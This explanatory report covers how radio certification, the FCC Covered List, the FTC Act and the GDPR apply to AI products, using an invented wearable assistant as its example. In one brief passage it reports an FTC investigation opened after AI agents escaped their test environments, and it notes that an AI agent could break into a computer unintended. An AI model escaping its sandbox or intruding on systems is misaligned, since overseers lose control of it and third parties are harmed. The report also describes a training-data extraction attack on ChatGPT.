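# How telecom, privacy and consumer rules govern AI products

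## Which existing rules catch an AI product

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products, such as chatbots, voice assistants and image-recognition cameras, must follow both AI-specific laws, which apply because a product is an AI system or model, and general rules, which apply whether or not a product uses AI. The AI-specific laws, including the European Union's AI Act and a growing number of US state statutes, are newer and fewer. Legislatures and agencies wrote the general rules for radio transmitters, telephone marketing, customer databases, advertising, lending and access for disabled people, many of them decades before anyone sold a chatbot. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so most of the rules that govern AI products there are general ones. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law in force since 2018, applied to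 AI products years before the AI Act did.

A general rule covers an AI product through its trigger, the fact that makes the duty apply. The trigger is nearly always something the product does or something the company does with it. US radio rules cover any device "capable of emitting radiofrequency energy", a definition that dates from 1970 and appears in *Marketing of Radio-frequency Devices* in eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. A Bluetooth headset meets that definition, and so does a headset that relays everything it hears to a language model. The GDPR's trigger is the use of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (Babwah Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera, 2025) notes that consumer laws in states such as Arizona and Minnesota forbid deceptive conduct in trade in technology-neutral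 wording. It also cites 2023 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator of consumer lending, in which the bureau wrote that lenders' duty to give specific reasons when they refuse credit has "no special exemption for artificial intelligence".

### An invented product

Suppose a US company makes a wearable assistant that clips to a jacket and has a microphone, a camera and a Bluetooth radio. It sends audio and images to an AI model on the company's servers and speaks the model's answers. It can also phone a restaurant or a dentist and speak on its owner's behalf. The company sells it in the United States and the EU and runs its European business from Dublin, where its managers decide how it uses European customers' data. Buyers may pay in instalments, and a second model decides who qualifies.

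Legally, the company is a radio manufacturer, a telephone caller, an advertiser and a lender, though it probably thinks of itself only as selling an assistant.

| What the wearable or its maker does | Main rules it triggers | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| Transmits over Bluetooth | US equipment authorization; EU Radio Equipment Directive | Federal Communications Commission (FCC); national authorities in the EU |
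| Records voices and faces | US wiretap laws; Illinois biometric privacy law; GDPR | Mostly private plaintiffs in the US; EU data protection authorities |
| Trains and runs a model on personal data | GDPR; US state privacy laws | EU data protection authorities; state attorneys general |
| Phones people with an artificial voice | US Telephone Consumer Protection Act | FCC; state attorneys general; private plaintiffs |
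| Advertises to consumers | FTC Act; state consumer laws | Federal Trade Commission (FTC); state attorneys general |
| Decides who gets credit | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act; GDPR | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, FTC and private plaintiffs; EU data protection authorities |
| Serves disabled users, or fails to | US disability and communications law; European Accessibility Act | Justice Department, FCC and private plaintiffs; national authorities in the EU |

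One feature can trigger several rules at once. A product's camera alone may expose the company to a privacy regulator in Europe, a class action in Illinois and, if the company has advertised the camera misleadingly, the FTC. These enforcers differ most in when they can step in.

### Approval before sale

The FCC, which regulates radio devices and telephone calls, can keep the wearable off the US market. Its marketing rules bar anyone from selling, advertising for sale or importing for sale a radio device without an equipment authorization. Narrow exceptions let the company take conditional orders if it tells buyers that delivery depends on approval, and show the wearable at a trade fair beside a notice that the FCC has not authorized it.

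A device can be authorized in two ways. Under a supplier's declaration of conformity, the company tests the device and vouches for it. A device that transmits on purpose, such as one with Bluetooth, generally needs certification, the stricter procedure, according to the FCC. An accredited laboratory tests the device, and a private certification body that the FCC recognises reviews the file and issues the grant. Equipment on the FCC's Covered List, which names equipment the government considers a national security risk, cannot be authorized. Under the eCFR text, that bar also applies to any product that contains a listed radio module.

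This power is real but covers only a small part of the product. The FCC's *Approval Guide* gives the programme's purposes as preventing harmful interference and enforcing related rules, such as limits on human exposure to radio energy and the compatibility of handsets with hearing aids. The wearable could pass every test even if its model gave dangerous medical advice. Other agencies have their own reviews for particular uses. *Application of Existing U.S. Laws to Artificial Intelligence Applications*, an outline by the industry group ACT | The App Association, notes that the Food and Drug Administration reviews AI diagnostic tools before sale. The company could face that review if it marketed the wearable as a way to detect disease, but a general-purpose assistant needs no such review.

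The FCC can also propose fines after the fact, but its penalty orders are not binding. Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court upheld the penalty system 8–1 in June 2026 for that reason. A company that refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and wins a fresh jury trial. Interest does not accrue in the meantime, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. The Congressional Research Service thinks more companies may now decline to pay and wait to see whether they are sued.

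### Action after harm

No US agency approves the wearable's advertising, its privacy policy or its model before launch. The FTC, the states and private plaintiffs come afterwards.

Section 5 of the FTC Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and an FTC memo (2025) on the agency's own powers sets out a separate test for each. A practice is deceptive if a statement, omission or conduct is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances on a material point, meaning one that matters to the consumer's choice. Suppose the company advertises that recordings never leave the wearable, but its servers keep them. This meets the test, because a reasonable buyer would believe the claim, and privacy matters in deciding whether to buy a microphone to wear all day. The FTC need not show that the company meant to deceive. Saying nothing about storage can also be deceptive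 if buyers would naturally assume that nobody keeps the recordings.

A practice can be unfair without any misleading claim. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. If strangers could easily take over the wearable and listen through it, the company might be acting unfairly even if it had never promised good security, because owners could do little to protect themselves.

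The difficult cases are those in which a customer does the harm. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, Zweifel-Keegan recounts the FTC's 2024 settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury and that possible misuse by others was not such proof. By the end of 2025, with Ferguson as chair, the FTC had vacated the order. The opposing view also has some merit, since the test covers conduct "likely to cause" injury, and a regulator that must wait for each fake review can act only after the harm has occurred.

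The FTC can investigate a company by issuing a civil investigative demand, which compels it to hand over documents and objects, give testimony and answer written questions. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the agency can also order reports from companies it does not suspect of wrongdoing. Its jurisdiction excludes banks and common carriers, among others.

The FTC has limited power to punish a first violation of section 5, which usually brings no fine unless the company knowingly broke a more specific rule. The FTC can ask a court for an injunction, and it can seek money for injured consumers if it shows that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It may also require a company to delete models built on unlawfully obtained data, which matters more to an AI developer than most fines would. Most companies that settle sign a consent order without admitting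 liability, and the FTC takes public comment for thirty days before making the order final. If a company breaks a final order, a federal court can impose a civil penalty for each violation.

State attorneys general, each state's chief legal officer, enforce similar consumer laws, often broader than the federal one, along with state privacy and civil rights statutes. They can act under these laws without an AI statute. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to the major AI companies about chatbots and children and warned that they would use the laws they had, according to National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (2026). However, Babwah Brennen and colleagues observe that these consumer statutes do not require audits, dataset disclosures or impact assessments, so enforcement may not start until someone has suffered a harm that the statute recognises.

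Some statutes let individuals sue companies directly. Illinois requires companies to get informed consent before collecting a person's faceprint or voiceprint, and people can sue over violations. Someone who only walked past the camera on another person's wearable could have a claim. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act allows damages of $500 or more for each unlawful call. Because damages add up across a class of plaintiffs, some companies worry more about these lawsuits than about the FTC.

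### The lead authority in Europe

The GDPR requires a company to have a legal ground, such as the user's consent or its own legitimate interests, before it uses anyone's personal data, but it does not require a regulator's approval to launch a product. Every EU country has at least one data protection authority, which can demand information, order a company to stop using data and impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover.

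When a company's data processing is cross-border, the authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment becomes the lead authority and deals with the company. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings the national authorities together. Its *How does cross-border cooperation work under the GDPR?* explains that processing is cross-border when it takes place in more than one country or substantially affects people in more than one. The other authorities concerned remain the contact for people in their own territory. An owner in Milan who objects to the wearable's recordings can therefore complain to Italy's authority, the Garante, while Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) investigates the company in Dublin. The DPC sends its draft decision to the other authorities, which may object. The EDPB's *Cooperation between authorities* reports that they reach consensus in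 the vast majority of cases, and the Board can settle the rest with a binding decision.

A nominal office in Dublin does not qualify a company for the GDPR's one-stop shop, under which a single lead authority oversees its cross-border processing. The European Data Protection Board issued an opinion in February 2024 on what counts as a main establishment, and Mason Hayes & Curran's *European Data Protection Board Clarifies the One Stop Shop Test* concludes that companies need robust decision-making and governance in place to benefit. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, and any national regulator may act against it directly, as Italy's Garante did in 2023 when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT. Even where there is a lead authority, another regulator can take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months.

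The company benefits from having one regulator to talk to. The DPC also practises what it calls supervision, talking informally with companies about products, often before launch. This lets it ask for changes that no formal rule would have produced in time. Complainants elsewhere are at a disadvantage because they depend on the pace of an authority in another country. Matheson's *New Era for Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, from another law firm, describes criticism of delays and of inconsistent national procedures. A new EU regulation sets deadlines, but only for cases that begin after 2 April 2027.

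### Five questions for judging oversight

Oversight here means an outside authority's ability to learn what a product does and to have it changed or stopped. A company can be subject to many rules but very little oversight. Five questions help distinguish rules from oversight.

A product's radio must be certified before release, but the FTC Act requires no prior approval. The GDPR imposes duties before launch, though no one necessarily checks that they are met. This timing matters more for AI products than for most, because a company can replace a wearable's cloud model overnight without changing the device's certified radio.

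Early action is of little use if the regulator cannot examine how the product works. The FCC's file on the wearable will describe its transmitter, while the FTC could demand the company's internal tests and emails. The National Law Review article advises AI companies to expect regulators to compare their public statements with what their engineers knew. Such records are better evidence of what a company knew than of what its model will do after the next update.

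Another test, and the plainest, is whether the authority has ever changed or stopped a product. Letters, hearings and open investigations do not count. Zweifel-Keegan cites press reports that the FTC opened a formal investigation in September 2026 into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, after AI agents had escaped their test environments. The investigation shows that the FTC thinks existing law covers AI agents, but it would count as oversight only once one of the companies had to do something differently.

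Court rulings and politics both affect how these rules are enforced. *FCC v. AT&T* left the FCC's fines standing but made them easier to ignore. Politics may matter more at the FTC. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) covers the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The legal tests are worded as before but used differently. The FTC, which vacated the Rytr order as a burden on innovation, proposed on July 1, 2026 to treat AI outputs as deceptive when a company steers them towards ideological aims it has not disclosed. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) traces the proposal to an executive order that also targets state AI laws. A company planning a product over several years cannot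 safely assume that the current reading of "deceptive" will last.

Finally, every trigger misses some harms. US hacking law requires that a person "intentionally access" a computer, and the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing in 2026 that this fits badly when an AI agent breaks in without anyone intending it. Insurance is among the most heavily regulated industries in the United States, yet Babwah Brennen and colleagues found no federal or state law that required insurers to test the accuracy of the models they use to set prices or review claims. Most states also let an insurer's model use data that closely tracks a protected trait such as religion, as long as it does not use the trait itself.

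## Getting an AI device through radio certification

Certification of the wearable assistant's Bluetooth radio begins with laboratory tests of how strongly it transmits, whether its signal stays inside the permitted frequency band and how much energy it leaks at other frequencies. Because owners wear the device, the company must also show that body tissue absorbs no more than 1.6 watts of radio energy per kilogram, averaged over one gram. Most Bluetooth chips transmit weakly enough to be exempt from the absorption measurement.

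The wearable's processor and other digital circuits also emit radio noise, though unintentionally. A supplier's declaration of conformity is enough for these circuits, so a single product often goes through both this procedure and certification. Small makers tend to reduce the work by buying a pre-certified Bluetooth module, so they mainly have to test the rest of the electronics.

The company then sends a certification body its test reports, photographs of the device inside and out, a block diagram and the user manual. It must name a US agent who can accept legal papers, and it must certify that the product is not "covered equipment", meaning equipment on the Covered List. Under the FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), the notice (DA 26-786) that put foreign robots on the list, the applicant must judge for itself whether the product fits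 any of the listed categories, and by signing it vouches that the product fits none. Cooley (2026), a law firm, warns that a false statement can lead the FCC to revoke authorizations the company already holds.

Once the certification body issues the grant, the wearable has an FCC ID, which anyone can use to look up the test results in a public database. Until then the marketing ban applies, with a further exception for prototypes. Even for robots on the Covered List, a company may import small batches for development and testing as long as it does not market or sell them, according to Skadden's *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

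### Changes after approval

The FCC sorts changes made after certification by their effect on the radio. A Class I change does not degrade the characteristics reported in the application, and the company generally doesn't have to file anything. A new battery supplier or an ordinary bug fix usually qualifies. A Class II change makes a reported characteristic worse but keeps it within the limits. For example, a new antenna might raise stray emissions without exceeding the limits. For a Class II change, the company must submit test results and wait for acceptance before it markets the modified version. If it redesigns the circuits that set the radio's frequency, or raises the maximum power, it normally needs a new grant of certification.

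A software update can also require a filing. An update that alters the frequency range, modulation type or maximum power of a software-controlled radio is a Class III change, which needs approval.

None of these classes concerns the AI model, so the company could replace the model without filing anything. A firmware update that kept the microphone on all day would probably count as a Class I change. Privacy and consumer law might well apply to the update, but the FCC would not learn of it through certification.

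### From named companies to product classes

The Covered List adds a check on who made a product or where it was made. Congress created the list in the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, at first to keep telephone companies from spending federal subsidies on risky equipment. In November 2022, on further instruction from Congress, the FCC stopped issuing new authorizations for listed equipment, which in effect keeps new models off the US market.

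The FCC's Covered List began in March 2021 with five Chinese companies: the telecom suppliers Huawei and ZTE, the radio maker Hytera, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. The FCC later added the Russian security company Kaspersky and several Chinese telephone carriers. On 22 December 2025 it listed all foreign-made drones and their critical components. It added foreign-made consumer routers on 23 March 2026. On 28 July 2026 it added power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, and "advanced robotic devices". *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes this as a shift from specific high-risk suppliers to entire categories of technology.

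The FCC can change the list, including these categories, only at the direction of national security authorities, according to an FCC (2026) fact sheet. For robots, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent its finding on 27 July, and an FCC bureau published the listing the next day with immediate effect. In *Tip of the Spear* (2026), Goel, Inman and colleagues at the law firm Holland & Knight call the mechanism "brutally fast, flexible and hard to judicially unwind". The speed has led to poor drafting. Cooley reports that the inverter definitions confused the industry, and the FCC replaced them on 20 August, just over three weeks after adopting them.

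A separate provision of a US defence law covers products from the Chinese drone maker DJI. The company challenged its listing in February 2026, both at the FCC and in a federal appeals court, according to *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup*. The FCC also revoked some authorizations that DJI and another Chinese maker, Autel, had obtained shortly before the December listing, but did not announce which devices were affected.

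The list now affects parts as well as finished products. On 22 July 2026 the FCC voted to refuse authorization to devices that contain key hardware from listed companies. According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the rule covers "logic-bearing" components and applies only to new applications. It took effect in October. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that the FCC promptly barred two unnamed devices because they contained chips from a Huawei subsidiary. Although the wearable is not a robot, its maker would therefore have to know who made its processor as well as its Bluetooth module.

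### Which robots the listing covers

A robot is an "advanced robotic device" only if it meets all of the following conditions, as Cooley sets them out:

- It can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from a human operator, in response to commands or to data from its sensors.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (two kilograms), including any ground station or dock.
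- It contains a sensor that can perceive its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote operation.

The software can run on the robot or on a remote server. K&L Gates notes that the definition includes AI model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. A Bluetooth connection is enough to meet the network condition, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds*.

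The definition excludes drones because they have their own entry. It also excludes connected vehicles, vehicles that run only on rails, underwater vehicles, medical devices such as surgical robots and powered wheelchairs, and robots fixed in one place, such as factory arms.

The listing covers robot vacuums that meet the four conditions, and most models that map a home and connect to Wi-Fi probably do. The FCC's guidance names both vacuums and robot lawn mowers, and an FCC spokesperson confirmed the point about vacuums to The Verge, a technology news site. A toy robot could be too light to be covered, and a robot with no network connection would not be covered. Warehouse vehicles that follow set routes have been harder to classify. On 3 August, K&L Gates thought that some of them might fall outside the listing. The FCC later revised its guidance, and Crowell's *FCC Clarifies Covered List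 for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* now advises that they may be covered.

### The domestic-content test

The listing applies only to "foreign-produced" robots. The law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) traces the definition to the Buy American rules for government purchasing. A robot is foreign-produced unless it is manufactured in the United States and domestic components make up more than 65 percent of the cost of all its components. The threshold rises to 75 percent for items delivered from 2029. (K&L Gates gives 70 percent for 2029, but the purchasing rule itself sets 75.)

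For robots built in the United States, the arithmetic works out as follows.

| Domestic components | All components | Domestic share | Delivered through 2028 | Delivered from 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | $10,000 | 60% | Fails | Fails |
| $6,500 | $10,000 | 65% | Fails, because the share must exceed 65% | Fails |
| $7,000 | $10,000 | 70% | Passes | Fails |
| $7,600 | $10,000 | 76% | Passes | Passes |

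A robot assembled in Mexico entirely from US parts also fails the test because it was not manufactured in the United States. Parts from allied countries earn no credit, so a German sensor counts against a robot just as a Chinese one would. Sidley warns manufacturers not to confuse this test with the Pentagon's purchasing rule, which does credit components from treaty partners.

Because the test measures cost, a robot can pass or fail it without becoming any more or less safe. The first robot in the table has $6,000 of domestic parts and $4,000 of foreign ones. If its foreign suppliers cut their prices by a fifth, the foreign parts cost $3,200, the domestic share rises to 65.2 percent and the robot passes. If instead the maker replaces $1,000 of foreign motors with US motors costing $1,500, domestic parts make up $7,500 of the $10,500 total, or 71.4 percent. The robot then passes until the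 end of 2028, but its parts cost $500 more.

The place of design does not matter to this test, so a robot designed abroad can be domestic. The origin of the AI model does not appear to matter either. Sidley observes that coverage depends entirely on where the hardware comes from, even though the definition of a robot mentions model weights. On that reading, a US-built robot running a Chinese model could get an authorization, while a robot built in Sweden running an American model would need an exemption.

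### Exemptions and existing models

A maker whose robot fails the test has until 1 January 2028 to apply for an exemption called a Conditional Approval. For robots, only the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) can grant one. The application covers the company's ownership, the origin of every component and a dated plan for moving production to the United States. According to Sidley, applicants must also state how many people they will hire, how many square feet of factory space they will add and how much they will invest. A company officer certifies the application, and the company then files quarterly reports. If it breaks its commitments, it can lose the approval and the right to apply again.

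The first robot exemptions came on 9 September 2026, six weeks after the listing. The FCC's *Conditional Approval and Exemption of Certain Routers and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) shows that they cover four robotic mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna and have no end date. By then, twenty-one router makers held approvals, including Netgear, Nokia and the Taiwanese company ASUS, but each approval expires after about eighteen months.

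The FCC can also waive its own rules. Intel uses foreign-made robots in its chip factories, and *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban* (Hess, 2026) reported that the company worried they would stop receiving equipment updates. Two days later, the FCC granted a one-year waiver to avoid disrupting the supply of US chip manufacturing to Intel's customers (Reuters, *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices*, 2026).

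Most existing robots need no exemption. Models that the FCC authorized before 28 July 2026 can still be imported, sold and used. But any new model or variant needs its own authorization, so a maker cannot update its range, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). The protection for existing models is not permanent either, because an FCC order of October 2025 set up a process for stopping sales of equipment it had already authorized. FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a step in June 2026 to bar imports of older approved models from companies named on the list. The FCC has not done this for robots, which the list identifies by place of production.

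Since December 2025, FCC rules have excluded listed equipment from the Class I and Class II procedures. Without a waiver, a robot that was still legal to own and sell could not have received a security patch once its category was listed. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) suspended this exclusion for robots on the day they were listed. Until at least 1 January 2029, makers may issue software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", which includes patches and updates that keep a device working with new operating systems. An update that gave an old robot new abilities would fit that wording less easily.

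The waiver does not cover hardware. A maker that needs to replace a discontinued part must petition separately, and Cooley advises that the change should not improve performance, support marketing the robot as a new model, or replace a US-made part with a foreign one.

### Security measure or trade policy

The government's security case rests partly on documented incidents, and K&L Gates lists three that the agencies cited. In early 2026 a vulnerability exposed the camera feeds, microphone audio and home maps of thousands of household robots, reportedly as many as 7,000. In September 2025 an exploit, publicly linked to robots from the Chinese company Unitree, let an attacker take over one machine and scan for others nearby. In April 2025 a report identified what may have been a pre-installed backdoor in foreign four-legged robots, which gave remote access to their cameras and full control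 of the robots. A robot that moves around a home or a power station with a camera and a network link is an attractive target for intruders, and whoever controls its updates could misuse it later even if it contains no malicious code today.

These incidents show that some foreign robots were insecure, but the listing covers foreign robots whether or not they are secure. A US-built vacuum with an open camera feed could pass radio certification, but a well-secured one from Japan could not be authorized without an exemption. The Commerce Department's rule on connected cars is narrower, applying to vehicles and parts with links to China or Russia and phasing in over several model years. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) suggests that the administration has begun to use the Covered List in place of the Commerce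 Department's powers.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, wants the rules to target identifiable threats. CCIA (2026) estimates that the FCC's 2026 listings could cost $5.3 billion over five years, and about $7.7 billion if the commission adopts its further proposals. The estimate covers all the year's listings, not only robots, and comes from a group that represents companies that would pay these costs. CCIA has a stronger argument in an article on Project DISCO, which contends that equipment from a close ally does not present the same security concern. The FCC's approvals for Husqvarna, Nokia and ASUS suggest that the government often agrees once it looks at a particular company.

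FCC chairman Brendan Carr has dismissed the criticism, saying the process was "working exceptionally well" (Neenan, 2026, *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions*).

Much of the dispute arises because the agencies named two different risks. The first is that a country that buys its robots abroad could lose its supply in a crisis. Requiring factories in the United States addresses that risk directly, and would make sense even if every foreign robot were perfectly secure. The second is hacking and surveillance, which factory space and hiring targets do very little to prevent. The security concern is probably sincere, but the remedy is mostly a trade measure. Sidley calls the exemption process industrial policy, and the terms support that description, since an applicant must commit to jobs and investment regardless of its security. The listing also leaves federal agencies free to buy foreign robots,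 which is odd if the robots are too dangerous to sell to the public, although other purchasing rules may limit what agencies can buy.

Alongside its July vote on components, the FCC proposed requiring lists of the hardware and software in a device, according to K&L Gates. The lists would give the commission information about device software that it now lacks. The FCC also proposed cutting the number of foreign-made robots a company may import for research and development from 4,000 to 40.

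### Security requirements in Europe

The EU checks a connected device's security wherever it was made. The 2014 Radio Equipment Directive requires radio products to be safe, avoid interference and use the spectrum efficiently. It also contains requirements that apply only to classes of product the European Commission selects. The Commission activated three of these through Delegated Regulation 2022/30, and they have applied since 1 August 2025, a year later than first planned because the technical standards were not ready.

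The first requirement is that internet-connected radio equipment must not harm the network or misuse its resources, for example by joining an attack on other computers. The second requires safeguards for personal data and privacy. It applies to internet-connected devices that process personal data, and to toys, childcare equipment and wearables that do so even without an internet connection. The third requires internet-connected devices that let people transfer money or virtual currency to have features that protect against fraud. The wearable assistant would have to meet the first two, and the third if its owner could pay for things with it. Medical devices are exempt because they have their own security rules.

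The maker usually demonstrates conformity itself, and can rely on its own assessment if it follows the European standard EN 18031 in full. The standard has three parts, one for each requirement. Its decision trees cover protections such as access control, authentication, secure storage and secure updates. For each protection, the maker records whether the device needs it and, if so, whether the device has it. The maker then draws up a technical file, signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product.

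A company that departs from the standard must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products. When the Commission approved the standard in January 2025, it also limited how far companies can rely on it. If a device lets its owner skip setting a password, for example, following the standard does not create a legal presumption that the device conforms, and the maker needs the outside assessment. After launch, national authorities can demand the technical file and order an unsafe product off the market.

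Under the European procedure, a maker must show that strangers cannot get into the device, which US certification does not require. Self-assessment is the procedure's weak point, since an authority may never read the maker's file. Neither procedure covers how the AI model behaves, so a maker can document its encryption and updates without anyone checking whether the assistant gives a child unsuitable advice. The FCC's rules on artificial-voice calls come under a separate statute and are not part of certification.

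### Germany's ban on the Cayla doll

Germany removed a talking doll called My Friend Cayla from sale eight years before the new European requirements took effect. The doll had a microphone, a speaker and a Bluetooth link to a phone app. The app sent a child's question over the internet for speech recognition, and the doll spoke the answer. The Bluetooth link had no effective protection, so a stranger with a phone about ten metres away could connect to the doll, listen to the room and talk to the child.

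On 17 February 2017 the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator for telecoms and other networks, announced that it had taken the Cayla doll off the market. It relied on section 90 of the Telecommunications Act, which banned transmitters that looked like another object, or were hidden inside an everyday one, and were particularly suited to recording private speech or images unnoticed. The doll's disguise and capacity to eavesdrop were enough, so the regulator did not need to prove that anyone had spied through one.

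The law banned owning such a device as well as selling it. The regulator said it did not intend to pursue parents and expected them to disable the dolls themselves. In November 2017 it used the same law against children's smartwatches with a remote listening function, after finding that some parents used the watches to listen to teachers during lessons. The prohibition remains in Germany's current telecommunications privacy law.

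The same rule could apply to the wearable assistant. A brooch-shaped device that recorded with no visible sign would be at real risk of breaking it in Germany. One that plainly looked like a recorder, or lit up whenever its microphone was on, would probably be allowed.

Under the requirements in force since 2025, Cayla's open Bluetooth link would count as a design fault that the maker would have to fix before sale. Neither rule covers another problem with the doll. The Norwegian Consumer Council examined Cayla in 2016 and found that the makers had programmed it to say how much it loved Disney films, and that the app's provider had a commercial relationship with Disney.

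## Using people's data to train a model

Once the wearable assistant is on sale, its maker will hold thousands of hours of customers' speech, and its engineers will probably want to train the next model on it. Radio certification doesn't cover that use, but in the EU the GDPR does, because training a model on recordings of people is a use of their personal data. The GDPR applies equally to a developer that copies public web pages or social media posts, since people keep their rights over information about themselves after they publish it.

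A commercial developer can realistically choose between two of the GDPR's six legal grounds, consent and legitimate interests. Consent must be specific and freely given, and people can withdraw it later, which causes problems once a model has been trained on their data. A developer that scrapes the web also cannot contact most of the people whose data it collects to ask for consent. Large developers therefore tend to rely on legitimate interests, and much of the legal argument in Europe is about how much that ground covers.

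### The legitimate interests test

A company relying on legitimate interests may use personal data without asking permission if it can justify doing so. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), from the Data Protection Commission (DPC), divides the justification into three parts, which are the company's interest, the need to use the data, and the balance between that interest and the rights of the people affected, especially children. The European Data Protection Board applied this test to AI in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 at the DPC's request.

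The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The Board's examples include building a chatbot to assist users and detecting fraud. "Improving our services" would probably be too vague, but the wearable's maker could say it wants the assistant to understand regional accents in noisy places. Few developers are likely to fail at this stage.

To show necessity, the company must explain why it could not reach the same goal by less intrusive means. For example, paid volunteers could record speech in cafés, or engineers could generate synthetic speech. If either would work about as well, training on customers' conversations is hard to defend. The company must also justify the quantity, so it would need a better reason to use ten years of recordings than to use one year.

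Most disputes concern the balance. The Board told regulators to consider what harm the training could do and whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way. Relevant facts include whether the data was public, what relationship the person had with the company and whether they knew the information was online. A line in a privacy policy does not by itself create a reasonable expectation. This test weighs against the wearable because many of the people whose voices it records have never dealt with the company.

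A developer can improve its position with safeguards, such as removing names, leaving time between notice and training, or letting people opt out without giving a reason. The Board added that a safeguard counts in the balance only if it goes beyond what the GDPR already requires. An ordinary privacy notice therefore doesn't count, but warning people a year before training might.

The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, argues that companies like Meta should have to ask users to opt in, because people wrote their posts for friends and followers, long before anyone proposed training a commercial model on them. Developers answer that so few people would opt in that the models would represent European languages and culture poorly. Both sides are probably right about the facts. The GDPR leaves the choice to a balancing test, which gives regulators and judges a great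 deal of discretion.

### Notice, objection and sensitive data

Companies must tell people about the training before it starts. In its AI guidance, the DPC insisted that explaining the training afterwards does not make up for missing notice (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). It also criticised notices that are hard to find or that sit inside features people never open. Some companies had withheld details for reasons they considered legitimate, such as keeping fraudsters from learning how a detection system works. A developer that did not get the data from the people concerned, such as a web scraper, need not write to each of them if that would take disproportionate effort, but it must still make the information public.

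Anyone whose data a company uses under legitimate interests can object. The law requires them to give grounds relating to their own situation and lets the company refuse if it has compelling reasons, but regulators have pushed developers to accept every objection. Objecting is much more effective before training than after, because developers have no practical and reliable way to remove one person's contribution from a finished model. The time between notice and training may therefore matter more than the design of the objection form.

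The company also needs a data protection impact assessment when the training is likely to pose a high risk. The assessment covers the planned use, the risks to people and the measures that reduce them. If a high risk remains, the company must consult the regulator before training. Otherwise it keeps the assessment and hands it over on request. A company that collected the data for another purpose generally has to show that training is compatible with that purpose.

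Stricter rules cover special category data, which includes information about health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. A company cannot rely on legitimate interests alone to use this data. It also needs an exception, such as explicit consent or proof that the person "manifestly" made the information public. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects a mixed dataset as a whole and cannot separate the items, the stricter rules apply to the whole dataset even if only one item is sensitive.

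Any large collection of web pages contains sensitive items, and so would a month of recordings from the wearable. A strict reading of the ruling would make most large-scale training unlawful. Opinion 28/2024 did not address special category data, so the hardest part of the problem was left to individual regulators and courts.

### When a model counts as anonymous

If a finished model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, and its owner can copy or sell it without handling deletion requests. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models store no personal data, because training turns text into numerical weights that hold no record of any individual. Experiments had already raised doubts about this. In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities spent about $200 on queries asking ChatGPT to repeat a single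 word forever, and it reproduced more than 10,000 passages of its training data, some containing people's contact details.

The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data can be anonymous, but is not always. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely both that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model and that anyone could obtain such data through ordinary queries, on purpose or by accident. The developer has to consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. A model designed to supply information about the individuals in its training data cannot qualify.

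A developer supports its claim with records of how it chose and cleaned the data, which training methods it used to limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted known attacks. In one such attack, membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Regulators then judge each model separately.

This test is sensible but unstable. The Board set no figure for how unlikely extraction must be, and attacks improve, so a model that passes this year could fail the next. The result also depends on access, because outsiders can examine a model with downloadable weights for as long as they like, whereas a company can limit and monitor queries to a model on its own servers. A cautious developer will assume that its general-purpose model is not anonymous.

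### If the training was unlawful

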